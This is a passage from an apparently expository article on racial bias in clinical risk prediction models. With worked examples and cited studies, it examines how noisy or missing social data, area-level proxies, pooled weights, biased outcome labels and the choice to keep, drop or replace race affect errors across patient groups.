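Suppose the outcome depends only on z, with a slope of 1, and that z has a variance of 1. Before the model has x, the unexplained variance is 1 in every group. Once it has x, the best slope equals the reliability, which can be written r, and the unexplained variance is

(1 − r)² + r² × Var(u) = 1 − r

If a social variable is recorded with a reliability of 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and the model fits a separate slope for each group, adding the variable reduces the unexplained variance from 1 to 0.1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. If the model instead uses one slope for everyone, and 80% of patients belong to the well-recorded group, the slope is 0.78. The unexplained variance is then 0.12 in the well-recorded group and 0.65 in the poorly recorded group, so sharing a slope reduces accuracy more for the poorly recorded group.

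The Florida diabetes records had many gaps. Education was unknown for 79.5% of patients, and these are the unknown shares by group in the cohort table of Huang and colleagues:

| Variable | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 81% | 77% | 82% |
| Housing | 61% | 51% | 67% |
| Financial constraints | 54% | 42% | 56% |
| Food security | 33% | 26% | 39% |
| Employment | 29% | 24% | 33% |
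| Marital status | 28% | 17% | 35% |

Black patients had the fewest unknowns in every row, and Hispanic patients had the most. Gaps in the records could therefore plausibly explain why the ridge model missed Hispanic patients so often (a ratio of 1.73 with individual-level variables alone), but they are unlikely to explain its errors on Black patients. However, a low share of unknowns doesn't prove that the entries are right. Staff may write more about Black patients' housing because they see these patients more often or assume there is a problem.

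Some of the entries are also hard to believe. The food variable had only two values, "having food insecurity" and "unknown", and 69% of the diabetes cohort had the former. That is very high for a group in which nearly a third had private insurance. In the 2026 study by Gou and colleagues, the corresponding variable also had two values, "unknown" (4%) and a category for nourished or well-developed patients (96%). "Well-developed, well-nourished" is a stock phrase in doctors' notes on a physical examination. In the study's table, none of the 17,857 patients was recorded as lacking food. Food insecurity was still among the model's most influential features, and the team attributed its effect to material deprivation, although the variable could only separate patients with an entry from the 652 without one. The same phrase, wrongly labelled, may account for the 69% in the diabetes cohort.

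The employment data in the 2026 study had a similar weakness. Only 877 patients, or 5%, had a usable value, though the study's causal graph linked employment directly to hospital stays. Smoking status was unknown for 99% of patients.

Both Florida studies at least kept "unknown" as a separate category. *Accounting for racial bias and social determinants of health in a model* (Hu, Cordella and colleagues, 2025) instead coded missing answers to a hospital survey of unmet needs, such as food, housing and transport, as 0, the same as "no need". The study used the records of 164,041 patients at Boston Medical Center who had high blood pressure or had shown signs of it. Its model predicted whether a patient would have at least one systolic reading (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers) above 160. It used 40 features, eight of them from the survey, and no clinical measurements.

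About 10% of Black patients and 2% of White patients had a need on record. Some of that difference is surely real, but the data don't distinguish patients who never saw the survey from those who reported no needs. The smoking variable suggests how much missing records can matter. In the paper, fewer than 12% of the patients had ever smoked, compared with 40% in the Florida diabetes cohort. Smokers also had five times the odds of a very high reading, a much stronger link than expected. Probably many smokers had no entry, and those with one were patients whom the staff saw often.

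Under-reporting is worse than ordinary missing data because nothing marks the values as missing. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) analyzes the effects of under-reporting one group's features more often than another's. In real data, this typically widened disparities, and standard methods for missing data typically failed to help. The paper's own methods, which adjust how the model is fitted or fill in likely values, had some success.

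Even when missing values are visible, developers often fill them in without asking why they are missing. According to *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025), researchers often assume that data are missing at random, although missing values tend to vary with socioeconomic status or demographic traits. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) proposes preserving the pattern of missing values while fitting a fair model, so that the information in it isn't lost. Some values are left blank intentionally, and the paper cites the National Cancer Institute's advice against filling those in.

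Keeping the blanks also creates a problem, because the model starts to predict from whether somebody recorded the information. The link between recording and the outcome can break when the staff or the software changes, as it probably did when Gou and colleagues applied the diabetes score to new patients.

### Equal errors can still leave a gap

The gap would also remain if records missed unstable housing equally often in both groups. In the earlier housing example, 20% of Black patients and 5% of White patients had unstable housing, and a perfect housing variable made the average prediction right in both groups. Suppose the records capture only half of the unstable housing in each group. Among patients with none recorded, the true risk is 12.2% for Black patients and 10.5% for White patients, because a larger share of the Black patients have unstable housing that was not recorded. The model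 predicts 11.3% for all of them because their records look the same.

| | No housing variable | Half of cases recorded | All cases recorded | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, Black patients | 12.5% | 13.2% | 14% | 14% |
| Average prediction, White patients | 12.5% | 11.8% | 11% | 11% |

The half-recorded variable removes about half of the error.

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved a general version of this for linear regression. They gave the model every advantage: unlimited data, an unbiased outcome, and features that would predict it perfectly if nothing blurred them. Then they added the same amount of random error to everyone's features. The error flattens the fitted slope, which pulls every prediction toward the average of the whole population. A group with an above-average need ends up with predictions that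 are too low, and the difference in average error between the groups is

gap = (1 − reliability) × slope × difference between the group averages

In one example, the true score averages 1 in the larger group and 4 in a group half that size, and the slope is 1. The reliability is 8/11, so the gap is 3/11 × 3, or 0.82. The model's predictions average 1.27 for the larger group and 3.45 for the smaller one. It underpredicts the smaller group by 0.55, twice the 0.27 by which it overpredicts the larger group, because the overall average is closer to the larger group's average.

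The theory covers omitted features too, since leaving a variable out is the same as recording it with unlimited error. Khani and Liang tested both kinds of error on data about crime in US communities, school grades and law students' grades. Error widened the gap in the crime and school data, where the groups had different averages, spreads and sizes, but made no difference in the law school data, where the groups were alike. None of these data were medical, but such differences between groups are normal in medicine. They also found that giving the model each person's group removes the difference in average error, but then two people with identical true circumstances get different predictions if they belong to different groups.

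### Area averages used as personal facts

A variable can describe a place accurately and still describe a patient who lives there badly. Suppose two ZIP codes have 1,000 patients each, and one is 80% White and the other 80% Black. In both, 10% of White patients and 40% of Black patients are poor, and poverty raises the risk of a hospital stay from 10% to 30%. The true average risk is therefore 12% for White patients and 18% for Black patients in each ZIP code.

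The poverty rate is 16% in the mostly White ZIP code and 34% in the mostly Black one. A model that uses only this rate predicts 13.2% for everyone in the first and 16.8% for everyone in the second. It underestimates risk most for Black patients in the mostly White area, whose prediction is almost 5 points below their group's true average. Across both areas, the average prediction for Black patients is 16.1%. It would be 15% with no poverty variable, so the area rate removes about a third of the 3-point shortfall.

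How much of the gap a ZIP code's poverty rate removes depends on segregation. If two ZIP codes were completely mixed, they would have the same poverty rate, and adding it would not reduce the gap. If they were completely segregated, the average prediction would be right for both racial groups, but the poverty rate would give the model the same information as a race label. A poor patient and an otherwise similar but better-off neighbour would still get the same predicted risk. Only a variable for each person's own poverty gives the right prediction in every case.

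Yang and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between race and county measures in the Boston intensive care data, but area measures differed much more by race in the Florida diabetes cohort. In the areas where Black patients lived, an average of 35% of residents had a low income and poor access to food, and the car theft rate was 0.27 per 100 people. The figures were 19% and 0.20 where White patients lived. Each difference is more than 0.8 of a standard deviation. If the values followed a bell curve and the groups were equal in size, someone could guess a patient's race from either variable alone and be right about two times in three. A model with 114 such variables could guess more accurately, so the contextual variables probably gave the Florida models a good deal of indirect information about race.

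Differences this large are further evidence that the preprints' 250-mile radius is a misprint. The cohort table also gives −0.17 as the average share of residents who are older people living far from a supermarket, but a share cannot be negative. The number may be a rescaled value or a coding error, and either way it is hard to know what information that variable gave the model about anyone's neighbourhood.

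Hu and colleagues also estimated household income from the patient's ZIP code, which they list as a limitation. By that estimate, 51% of Black patients and 22% of White patients were below the cohort median. Estimated income had a weight of −0.06 in their logistic regression, compared with 0.67 for age. This small weight doesn't show that income has little effect on blood pressure, because the model didn't include patients' actual incomes.

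Area variables can also be useful in themselves, not only as substitutes for personal ones. Lines, Long and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificially intelligent social risk adjustment* that local conditions are often associated with health in their own right. A neighbourhood without a pharmacy is inconvenient for all its residents, rich or poor. An area measure is the correct variable for such effects if the area is small enough that its residents share the condition. Counties are usually too large for this.

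Researchers can get personal facts without relying on clinicians to write them down. The Census Bureau (2026) worked with Stanford University and the American Board of Family Medicine to link the records of more than 2.8 million primary care patients to its own data. Researchers could then compare eight common area measures with three socioeconomic measures of the patients themselves, using diagnoses and deaths as the outcomes. This is the right kind of test, but hospitals can't run their risk models on such data because individual census answers are confidential by law. They would have to ask patients directly.

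### One set of weights for everyone

A gap can remain even when the social variable is personal, accurate and complete for every patient. This can happen if the variable has a different relationship to risk in different groups and the model has only one weight for it.

Let the variable have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. In the larger group, with 80% of the patients, the true slope is 1.0, and in the smaller group it is 0.5. Fitting one slope b to everyone by least squares means minimizing

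0.8 × (1.0 − b)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − b)²

A single slope fitted to both groups is the weighted average of their separate slopes, 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The excess squared error is (1.0 − 0.9)² = 0.01 in the larger group and 16 times as much, (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16, in the smaller one.

That factor of 16 is the ratio of the group sizes squared, (80/20)², and doesn't depend on how different the slopes are. In the Florida diabetes cohort, the factor would have been 1.6 with only the White and Black patients, and more than 100 with only the White and Hispanic patients. Pooling (fitting one model to all groups together) therefore explains errors on Hispanic patients in Florida much better than errors on Black patients, who made up 39% of the cohort and had a good deal of influence on the weights.

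Fitting one slope to all groups can even cause a useful variable to worsen predictions for the smaller group. Leaving the variable out is the same as setting its slope to 0, so the excess error is then the square of the group's true slope.

| True slope, larger group | True slope, smaller group | Pooled slope | Excess error in smaller group without the variable | With the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
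| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

In the second row, adding the variable makes predictions about ten times worse by this measure for the smaller group, but much better for the larger group and on average. When both slopes are positive, the smaller group's predictions get worse whenever the pooled slope is more than twice that group's own slope.

A group's squared error doesn't determine how many of its patients a model misses. If the true slope is 1.0 in the larger group and 0.5 in the smaller one, the model overestimates risk for people in the smaller group who live in the worst conditions, causing false alarms. If the smaller group's slope were 1.5, the pooled slope would be 1.1 and the model would underestimate the same people's risk. A hospital using it would then miss patients it was trying to find.

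How often slopes really differ by race is not well established. Hu and colleagues give some direct evidence, because they fitted separate logistic regressions to Black and White patients. These are some of the weights:

| Feature | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Needs help with transport | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Needs help with food | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Needs help with employment | 0.01 | 0.03 |
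| Speaks Spanish | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The model's weights are weak evidence for the team's conclusion that structural barriers such as food and transport matter more for Black patients and personal factors such as marital status matter more for White patients, though the conclusion may be true. The team rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no feature depends on how common "yes" is. About 10% of Black patients and 2% of White patients had some social need on record, which gives standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.15. If the team rescaled within each group, a need that carried the same risk for everyone would get twice the weight in the model for Black patients, which matches the difference for food. If it used one scale for both groups, the comparison is fairer, but the penalty on large weights still shrinks the weight of a rare answer more than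 that of a common one. The table also has no confidence intervals. Rescaling can't explain why the weight for Spanish speakers changes sign between the groups, although Spanish speakers may be a small share of the Black patients.

Flexible models such as XGBoost can reduce the problem because they don't have to fit a single slope for all patients. A tree can split patients by race, or by something related to it such as the local crime rate, and then use the social variable differently in each group. That may be why XGBoost had the more equal ratios in the Florida diabetes study.

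Sometimes the slopes differ only because the model lacks another social variable, and then better data helps. Suppose distance from a pharmacy matters a great deal for people who live alone (a slope of 1.2) and little for people who live with family (0.2). If 80% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group live alone, the slopes for the two groups are 1.0 and 0.5, as in the first example. A flexible model with both variables would predict correctly for everyone without using race. Ridge regression would also need the product of the two variables as a feature.

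A flexible model doesn't help if no feature distinguishes the patients who need a different slope, and it helps less when those patients are few. Fitting algorithms prioritize the changes that reduce total error most. In the 80/20 example, giving each group its own slope reduces the average squared error by 0.04. If the smaller group has 5% of the patients instead of 20%, the reduction is only 0.012, so the algorithm will probably use its splits on something else first, and developers often stop the fitting early to avoid learning from noise. Even when a tree does isolate a small group, its estimates for that group are based on few patients.

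Training data can include very few patients from a particular group, as in Gou and colleagues' study. Its XGBoost model had race as a feature, so it could have learned different patterns for Hispanic patients. But the undersampled training set had only 1,050 people, of whom about 80 would have been Hispanic, and the model fitted to it missed Hispanic patients more often than White patients. More Hispanic patients would have helped, whereas more features about the same 80 people would probably have made things worse, since a model with more variables is more likely to fit accidental patterns in a small group.

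### When the outcome measures care

All of this assumes that the outcome in the records is the event the hospital wants to predict. A hospital stay requires both being ill enough to need one and being admitted. Someone who needs a stay may not get one because they have no insurance, live far away, distrust hospitals, or see a doctor who sends them home.

Suppose 10% of White patients and 10% of Black patients become ill enough to need a hospital bed, but 80% of those White patients and only 60% of those Black patients are admitted.

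| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill enough to need a bed | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted | 80 | 60 |
| Base rate in the records | 8% | 6% |
| Ill but not admitted | 20 | 40 |

A model that flags every patient who is later admitted and nobody else would have an AUROC of 1, an FNR and FPR of 0, and perfect calibration in both groups. It would still miss 20% of the ill White patients and 40% of the ill Black patients. No fairness measure calculated from the records can detect this, because the 60 ill patients who were never admitted count as correct predictions.

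Adding features can't reveal it either, because features improve a model by bringing its predictions closer to the recorded outcome. Even excellent data on housing and income would only help the model reproduce the recorded rates of 8% and 6%. But the records also fit a different explanation. If 7.5% of Black patients became ill and 80% of them were admitted, the recorded rate would also be 6%, and the model would be fair. Only information from outside the records can distinguish the two possibilities.

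The best-known real case is the US cost model mentioned earlier, a commercial program that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The program did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for consideration, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 18% to 47%.

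The researchers then fitted new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Because the patients and features were the same, this is clear evidence that the choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of inputs.

Later work has shown that extra features can do active harm in this situation. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that developers should leave a feature out if, given the other features, it is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Their example comes from criminal justice. Police patrol some areas more heavily, so where a person lives can predict arrest much better than it predicts crime.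 A medical version might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Better-off area | Deprived area |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who become ill | 10% | 12% |
| Share of ill patients admitted | 80% | 60% |
| Admissions in the records | 8.0% | 7.2% |

Without an area variable, and with equal numbers from both areas, the model predicts 7.6% for everyone. With an accurate deprivation index, it predicts a lower risk for people in the deprived area than for people in the better-off one, although more people in the deprived area are ill. Adding a true and relevant social fact therefore made the ranking worse. To apply the rule, a developer must know how the feature relates to the true outcome, which nobody measured. The developer would have to argue from outside evidence, such as surveys of people's health.

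In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) try to make such arguments more systematic. They use causal diagrams to set out when a proxy outcome counts as biased, and how far one can use the proxy to judge fairness on the true outcome. They tested their ideas on simulated data and on synthetic health insurance data for a care management programme much like the one Obermeyer's team studied. The approach helps by making a developer's assumptions visible, but its conclusions still depend on those assumptions being right.

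Choosing a model's inputs carefully gives partial protection against bias in its training data. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) added a racial bias to past university admission scores and fitted models to them. Models that used opaque numerical summaries of the applications reproduced the bias, while models limited to features from an explicit list of criteria did not. But in another experiment, the criteria-based models chose worse classes as the simulated advantage grew, and eventually worse ones than the opaque models chose. The researchers conclude that low measured bias doesn't protect against every form of bias in the outcome. A hospital would also have trouble drawing up a similarly clean list of features, because diagnoses and social conditions are closely tied to access to care.

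Bias in the outcome can also make a group look sicker than it is. Hu and colleagues counted a patient as having uncontrolled blood pressure after a single reading above 160. If each reading has a 5% chance of being that high, a patient with ten readings has a 40% chance of meeting the definition. They report that 86.5% of patients didn't have frequent readings. In the records, 46% of Black patients and 29% of White patients had a very high reading. Other studies provide good evidence that uncontrolled blood pressure is more common among Black Americans, but some of this difference may come from how often patients were measured. Black patients lived 17 miles from the hospital on average and White patients 47 miles, so Black patients may well have visited more often. Measurement frequency may also explain some of the difference by social need. Patients have to come to a clinic to fill in the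 social needs survey, and 57% of those who reported a need had a very high reading, compared with 36% of patients overall.

Some people are missing from the data. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) considers datasets that include only people selected by an earlier decision, such as loan applicants whom a bank accepted. A model can satisfy equalized odds among those people but violate it among all applicants, even if the earlier decisions were fair. Clinical data are filtered in a similar way. Suppose a model misses 40% of the hospitalized patients in its data, among both White and Black patients, but 10% of the White patients and 25% of the Black patients who need a hospital never appear in the data, so they can't be flagged. The model then misses 46% of all White patients and 55% of all Black patients who need a hospital.

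Choosing a better outcome for the model to predict would fix all of these problems. Deaths are a good candidate because official records include people who never saw a doctor, but deaths also depend on treatment and are too rare for many purposes. Laboratory results measure illness more directly than admissions or costs, if the hospital tests everyone, not only the patients who come in.

### What better data could do for the Florida score

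Incomplete records and small numbers are both likely causes of the gap for Hispanic patients in the diabetes cohort. UF Health could reduce the missing information by asking every patient the same questions in the patient's own language. But the cohort would still have fewer than 500 Hispanic patients, and the model's weights would still come almost entirely from other patients' data, so the team would also need to recruit more Hispanic patients or use data from other hospitals.

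The neighbourhood variables are a more likely cause of the remaining gap than missing data or pooling. The ridge model's Black-to-White ratio got worse when they were added, while Black patients had the most complete records and were numerous enough that pooling shouldn't have hurt them much more than White patients. A few direct questions about income, food and transport could replace many of the neighbourhood variables, and it would be easy to check whether the ratio came back down.

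Even a ratio of 1.0 would describe only admissions to UF Health's own hospitals, because the team identified hospital stays from that system's records. Linking the cohort to Florida's statewide hospital discharge records would show how many stays elsewhere the outcome missed in each group, but it would not identify people who needed a hospital stay and never got one.

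## Removing race or replacing it with social variables

Better social data take years to collect, and many US hospitals and medical societies have started with the quicker step of changing how their tools use race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. A developer can keep race, drop it, or replace it with social variables that might explain why risk differs between racial groups. The choice often has little effect on a model's overall accuracy but a large effect on which patients it flags.

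### What a race feature does

In logistic regression without a penalty, the fitting ends at the weights for which, for every feature x,

Σ x × (y − predicted risk) = 0

where the sum runs over all patients, and y is 1 for a patient who had the event and 0 for one who did not. Suppose x is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The zeros remove everyone else from the sum, so the predicted risks of the Black patients must add up to the number of them who had the event. Their average predicted risk therefore equals their recorded event rate. Without the race feature, only the average over all patients has to match.

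Including race as a feature moves each group's average prediction to the rate in the records. If the other features alone would give Black patients an average risk of 12%, adding race raises their predictions when the recorded rate is 14% and lowers them when it is 10%. Whether that helps them depends on whether the records are accurate.

The feature also adds the same amount to every Black patient's weighted sum, so it changes their ranking relative to each other only through small shifts in the other weights. In effect, it gives Black patients a separate threshold. With a race weight of 0.3 and a threshold of 20%, a model flags the same Black patients as it would without the race term at a threshold of 15.6%. Developers can also add an interaction, a feature that multiplies race by another feature such as cancer stage, so that stage can have a different weight in each group.

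### Keeping race

The main argument for keeping race is that a model without it can be inaccurate for minority patients in particular. If a group has a higher rate of an illness for reasons the other features don't capture, a race-free model will underestimate its members' risk.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, using data from 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. Their models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could follow high-risk patients more closely. The features described the patient and the tumour and included no social variables. The team flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, a threshold they set low because a missed recurrence does far more harm than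 an unnecessary test. They compared a model that left out race with one that included race and its interaction with cancer stage.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| FNR without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| FNR with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| FPR without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
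| FPR with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed Black patients' recurrences 2.7 times as often as White patients', and adding race brought the ratio to 0.9. Adding race raised the predicted risk for the three groups with more recurrences and lowered it for White patients, as the equation above implies.

However, the model with race did not find more recurrences overall. Applying these rates to the size of each group gives about 34 missed recurrences with either model. Without race, about 7 of these were in White patients and 27 in all other patients, while with race, about 17 were in each group. These numbers are small, and the 95% interval for the false-negative rate in White patients without race runs from 0.8% to 6.2%.

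Including race also improved calibration for Black patients. The calibration slope measures how steeply actual risk rises with predicted risk, and 1 is ideal. Without race, the slope was 1.51 for Black patients, so the model overestimated risk for those at low risk and underestimated it for those at high risk. With race, the slope was 1.09.

Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out can make a model less fair, but their net benefit figures support this less clearly. Adding race raised net benefit for Hispanic patients and for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but lowered it slightly for White and Black patients. Among Black patients, the model with race found about one more recurrence and raised about 47 more false alarms. At a 5% threshold, 19 false alarms offset one recurrence found, so the result was a small loss in net benefit. For Hispanic patients, following everyone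 closely had a higher net benefit than using any of the team's models, with or without race.

The team also tried using race more heavily, by letting it interact with every feature in one model and by fitting a separate model to each group. The separate models brought the four FNRs to between 8.3% and 9.5%, but they flagged 86% of the Hispanic patients who had no recurrence, and the AUROC for Hispanic patients fell from 0.72 to 0.68. The 937 Hispanic patients, with perhaps 120 recurrences among them, provided too little data to fit a good separate model.

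### Race as a correction for uneven records

Including race can also help a model when a feature is less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studies family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors record less well for patients who are not White. A blank family history is weaker evidence of low risk if nobody asked the patient about their relatives, but a race-free model treats the blank the same way for everyone.

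The data came from 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mostly at community health centres in twelve southeastern states. About 69% were Black. Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to develop colorectal cancer over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%).

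Zink and colleagues fitted one model with the features of a standard cancer risk tool and another that added race and an interaction between race and family history. These are the odds of cancer in the model with race, compared with a White participant who reported no family history and was otherwise the same:

| | No known family history | Known family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
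| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The race-free model had to apply the same odds ratio for family history, 1.26, to both groups. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race largely corrected this. It also raised the proportion of Black people in the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%, so a screening programme that used the model with race would have invited more Black people.

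Uneven records are probably only part of the explanation. Suppose family history multiplied Black participants' odds of cancer by 1.74, as it did for White participants in a simpler model, but half of the Black participants with a family history had none on record. About 6% of those with no recorded history would then have a hidden one, raising that group's average risk by only about 5%. The measured odds ratio would still be around 1.66, but it was 0.98, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.29. Some of the recorded family histories must also be wrong, or family history must predict cancer less well in this group for some other reason.

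The correction also makes predictions worse for some individuals. A Black participant who knows for certain that her mother had colorectal cancer gets almost the same prediction as one who reports no family history, because the corrected model gives her answer little weight. It would be better to ask every patient properly about family history, and Zink and colleagues agree that adjusting for race is no substitute for better data. Still, their result is relevant to whether social variables can replace race, because it held when they added education, household income and insurance to the models.

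### Dropping race

The argument for dropping race starts from the principle that patients with the same symptoms and test results should get the same care. A race term can give two such patients different risk estimates because of what happened to other people recorded as the same race. Race is also a social category, and medical records often get it wrong. Including it can lead doctors to treat a social difference as a biological one. Khor and colleagues accept that dropping race is the natural choice for those who define fairness as treating similar patients equally, while keeping it suits those who care more about equal health outcomes.

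A further, statistical argument for removing race is that if the recorded outcome is a decision doctors made, a race feature lets the model reproduce any bias in those decisions. The clearest recent example is *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026), which covers 376,211 emergency department visits to the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC-IV records. The team trained a neural network that used what staff know on arrival, such as age, vital signs, the main complaint and an urgency score, to predict whether a visit would end in admission.

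The researchers trained one version of the model with race and one without, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and repeated this 50 times. Any consistent difference should therefore come from including race. The AUROC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended in admission | 43% | 29% | 25% |
| FNR without race | 35% | 46% | 51% |
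| FNR with race | 35% | 57% | 61% |
| FPR without race | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| FPR with race | 18% | 7% | 6% |

Adding race raised the Black-to-White FNR ratio from 1.32 to 1.64 and the Hispanic-to-White ratio from 1.45 to 1.77. On average it raised the predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. (The paper's abstract gives smaller shifts for Black and Hispanic patients, because it uses figures from data that the team had rebalanced to give every racial group the same number of visits.)

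Black patients in the test data had 7,113 admissions, and the version with race missed about 735 more of them than the version without it. It also made about 770 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy for Black patients was slightly higher. If doctors admitted exactly the patients who needed a bed, including race made the model slightly more accurate. If doctors sent home Black patients but would have admitted White patients in the same condition, including race helped the model repeat that mistake. White patients may also have had more chronic illnesses, which the model had no information about. We can't distinguish these explanations using the emergency department data, and Licoppe and colleagues are right to say that their results aren't causal. They recommend against using race in such models unless developers first check its effects, and suggest using it to audit a model's errors instead.

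Including race reduced missed cases for minority patients in the cancer study and increased them in the emergency department study. Both results occurred because race moved minority patients' predictions toward their recorded outcome rates, which were higher than White patients' for cancer recurrence and lower for hospital admission. A returning cancer is also much harder to overlook than a need for hospital admission, though Khor and colleagues identified recurrences partly from patterns of care, which may contain errors.

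### Why a model without race is not blind to it

Dropping race leaves every feature related to race in the data, and fitting the model gives those features part of the weight that race would have had. In an invented example with equal numbers of Black and White patients, 60% of Black patients and 20% of White patients live in a deprived area. The true risk is 10%, plus 2 percentage points for living in a deprived area and 4 percentage points for being Black. Those 4 points stand for everything else that differs between the groups.

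| | True risk | Prediction without race |
|---|---|---|
| White, better-off area | 10% | 11.3% |
| White, deprived area | 12% | 15% |
| Black, better-off area | 14% | 11.3% |
| Black, deprived area | 16% | 15% |

Without race, the model adds 3.7 points for a deprived area instead of 2, because three-quarters of the residents are Black and the area feature now acts as a proxy for race. The model still predicts a higher average risk for Black patients than for White patients (13.5% against 12.1%), but the gap is much smaller than the true one (15.2% against 10.4%). Its largest errors are for people who don't live where most of their group lives. It overestimates risk by 3 points for White patients in deprived areas and underestimates it by 2.7 points for Black patients in better-off areas.

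Real models have many such features, including the neighbourhood measures in the Florida diabetes data. Insurance type, language and past emergency visits can carry similar information. The cost program that Obermeyer's team studied didn't use race and was still badly biased.

Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, call dropping race in the hope of making a model fair "fairness through unawareness". They advise including race only when it makes a model fairer and the developer understands what race stands for. This is sensible, but the developer has to fit the model with and without race before deciding.

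### Replacing race

Replacing race with other variables is meant to address both sides' concerns. If race adds no predictive information once a model has good data on housing, income and other conditions, as in the first housing example, two patients in the same circumstances get the same prediction. The replacements can also be clinical. UTICalc, the calculator for urinary infections in young children, replaced race with two clinical features in 2022. According to Anderson and colleagues, the 2020 version kept race but alerted the doctor whenever race alone had pushed a child over the threshold. The developers had found that removing race without replacing it narrowed the gap in sensitivity and made little difference to how many infections the calculator detected.

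The most widely promoted replacement for a race-based tool is PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association that estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over 10 and 30 years. Its predecessor, the Pooled Cohort Equations, had separate versions by race and sex. PREVENT keeps the separation by sex but doesn't use race. Its standard features include age, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, medication and kidney function. Doctors can add two laboratory measures and the Social Deprivation Index, a score for the patient's ZIP code.

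The basic version of PREVENT therefore drops race without replacing it with a social variable. The optional deprivation index has the usual weaknesses of area measures. The data were also far from balanced. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, the developers used records from 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* reports that they fitted the versions with the index only to the subset of people for whom they had that measure.

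Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed evaluation by racial group in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*. They applied the basic equations to 361,778 primary care patients at Sutter Health in Northern California and followed them for eight years on average. Their calibration slopes are above 1 where the equations underestimated risk and below 1 where they overestimated it.

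| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C statistic, all cardiovascular disease | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Slope, all cardiovascular disease | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| Slope, disease from clogged arteries | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Slope, heart failure | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.19 |

For cardiovascular disease as a whole, the equations underestimated risk about equally for Black and White patients, which is encouraging for a tool that doesn't use race. For disease from clogged arteries, such as heart attacks, the underestimate was larger for Black patients. If each group's calibration slope applied from zero upward, a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of 12.1% for Black patients, 10.8% for White patients and 8.6% for Asian patients. A doctor who prescribes statins above a fixed predicted risk would then treat some Black patients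 too late and some Asian patients too early.

PREVENT outperformed the older race-specific equations overall and in each racial group. A race-free tool can therefore perform better than one that includes race, but removing race may not have caused the improvement, because PREVENT also used newer data and a measure of kidney function. The evaluation excluded 339,715 people who lacked a measurement such as cholesterol, and they may have had less contact with doctors than the people it included.

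The results for smaller groups are a good argument against simply putting race back. The slope for all cardiovascular disease was 0.99 for Asian Indian patients, 0.77 for Filipino patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients. A single correction for "Asian" patients would lower predicted risk by the same proportion in all three groups. Predictions for Asian Indian patients, which were accurate, would become too low, and predictions for Chinese patients would still be too high.

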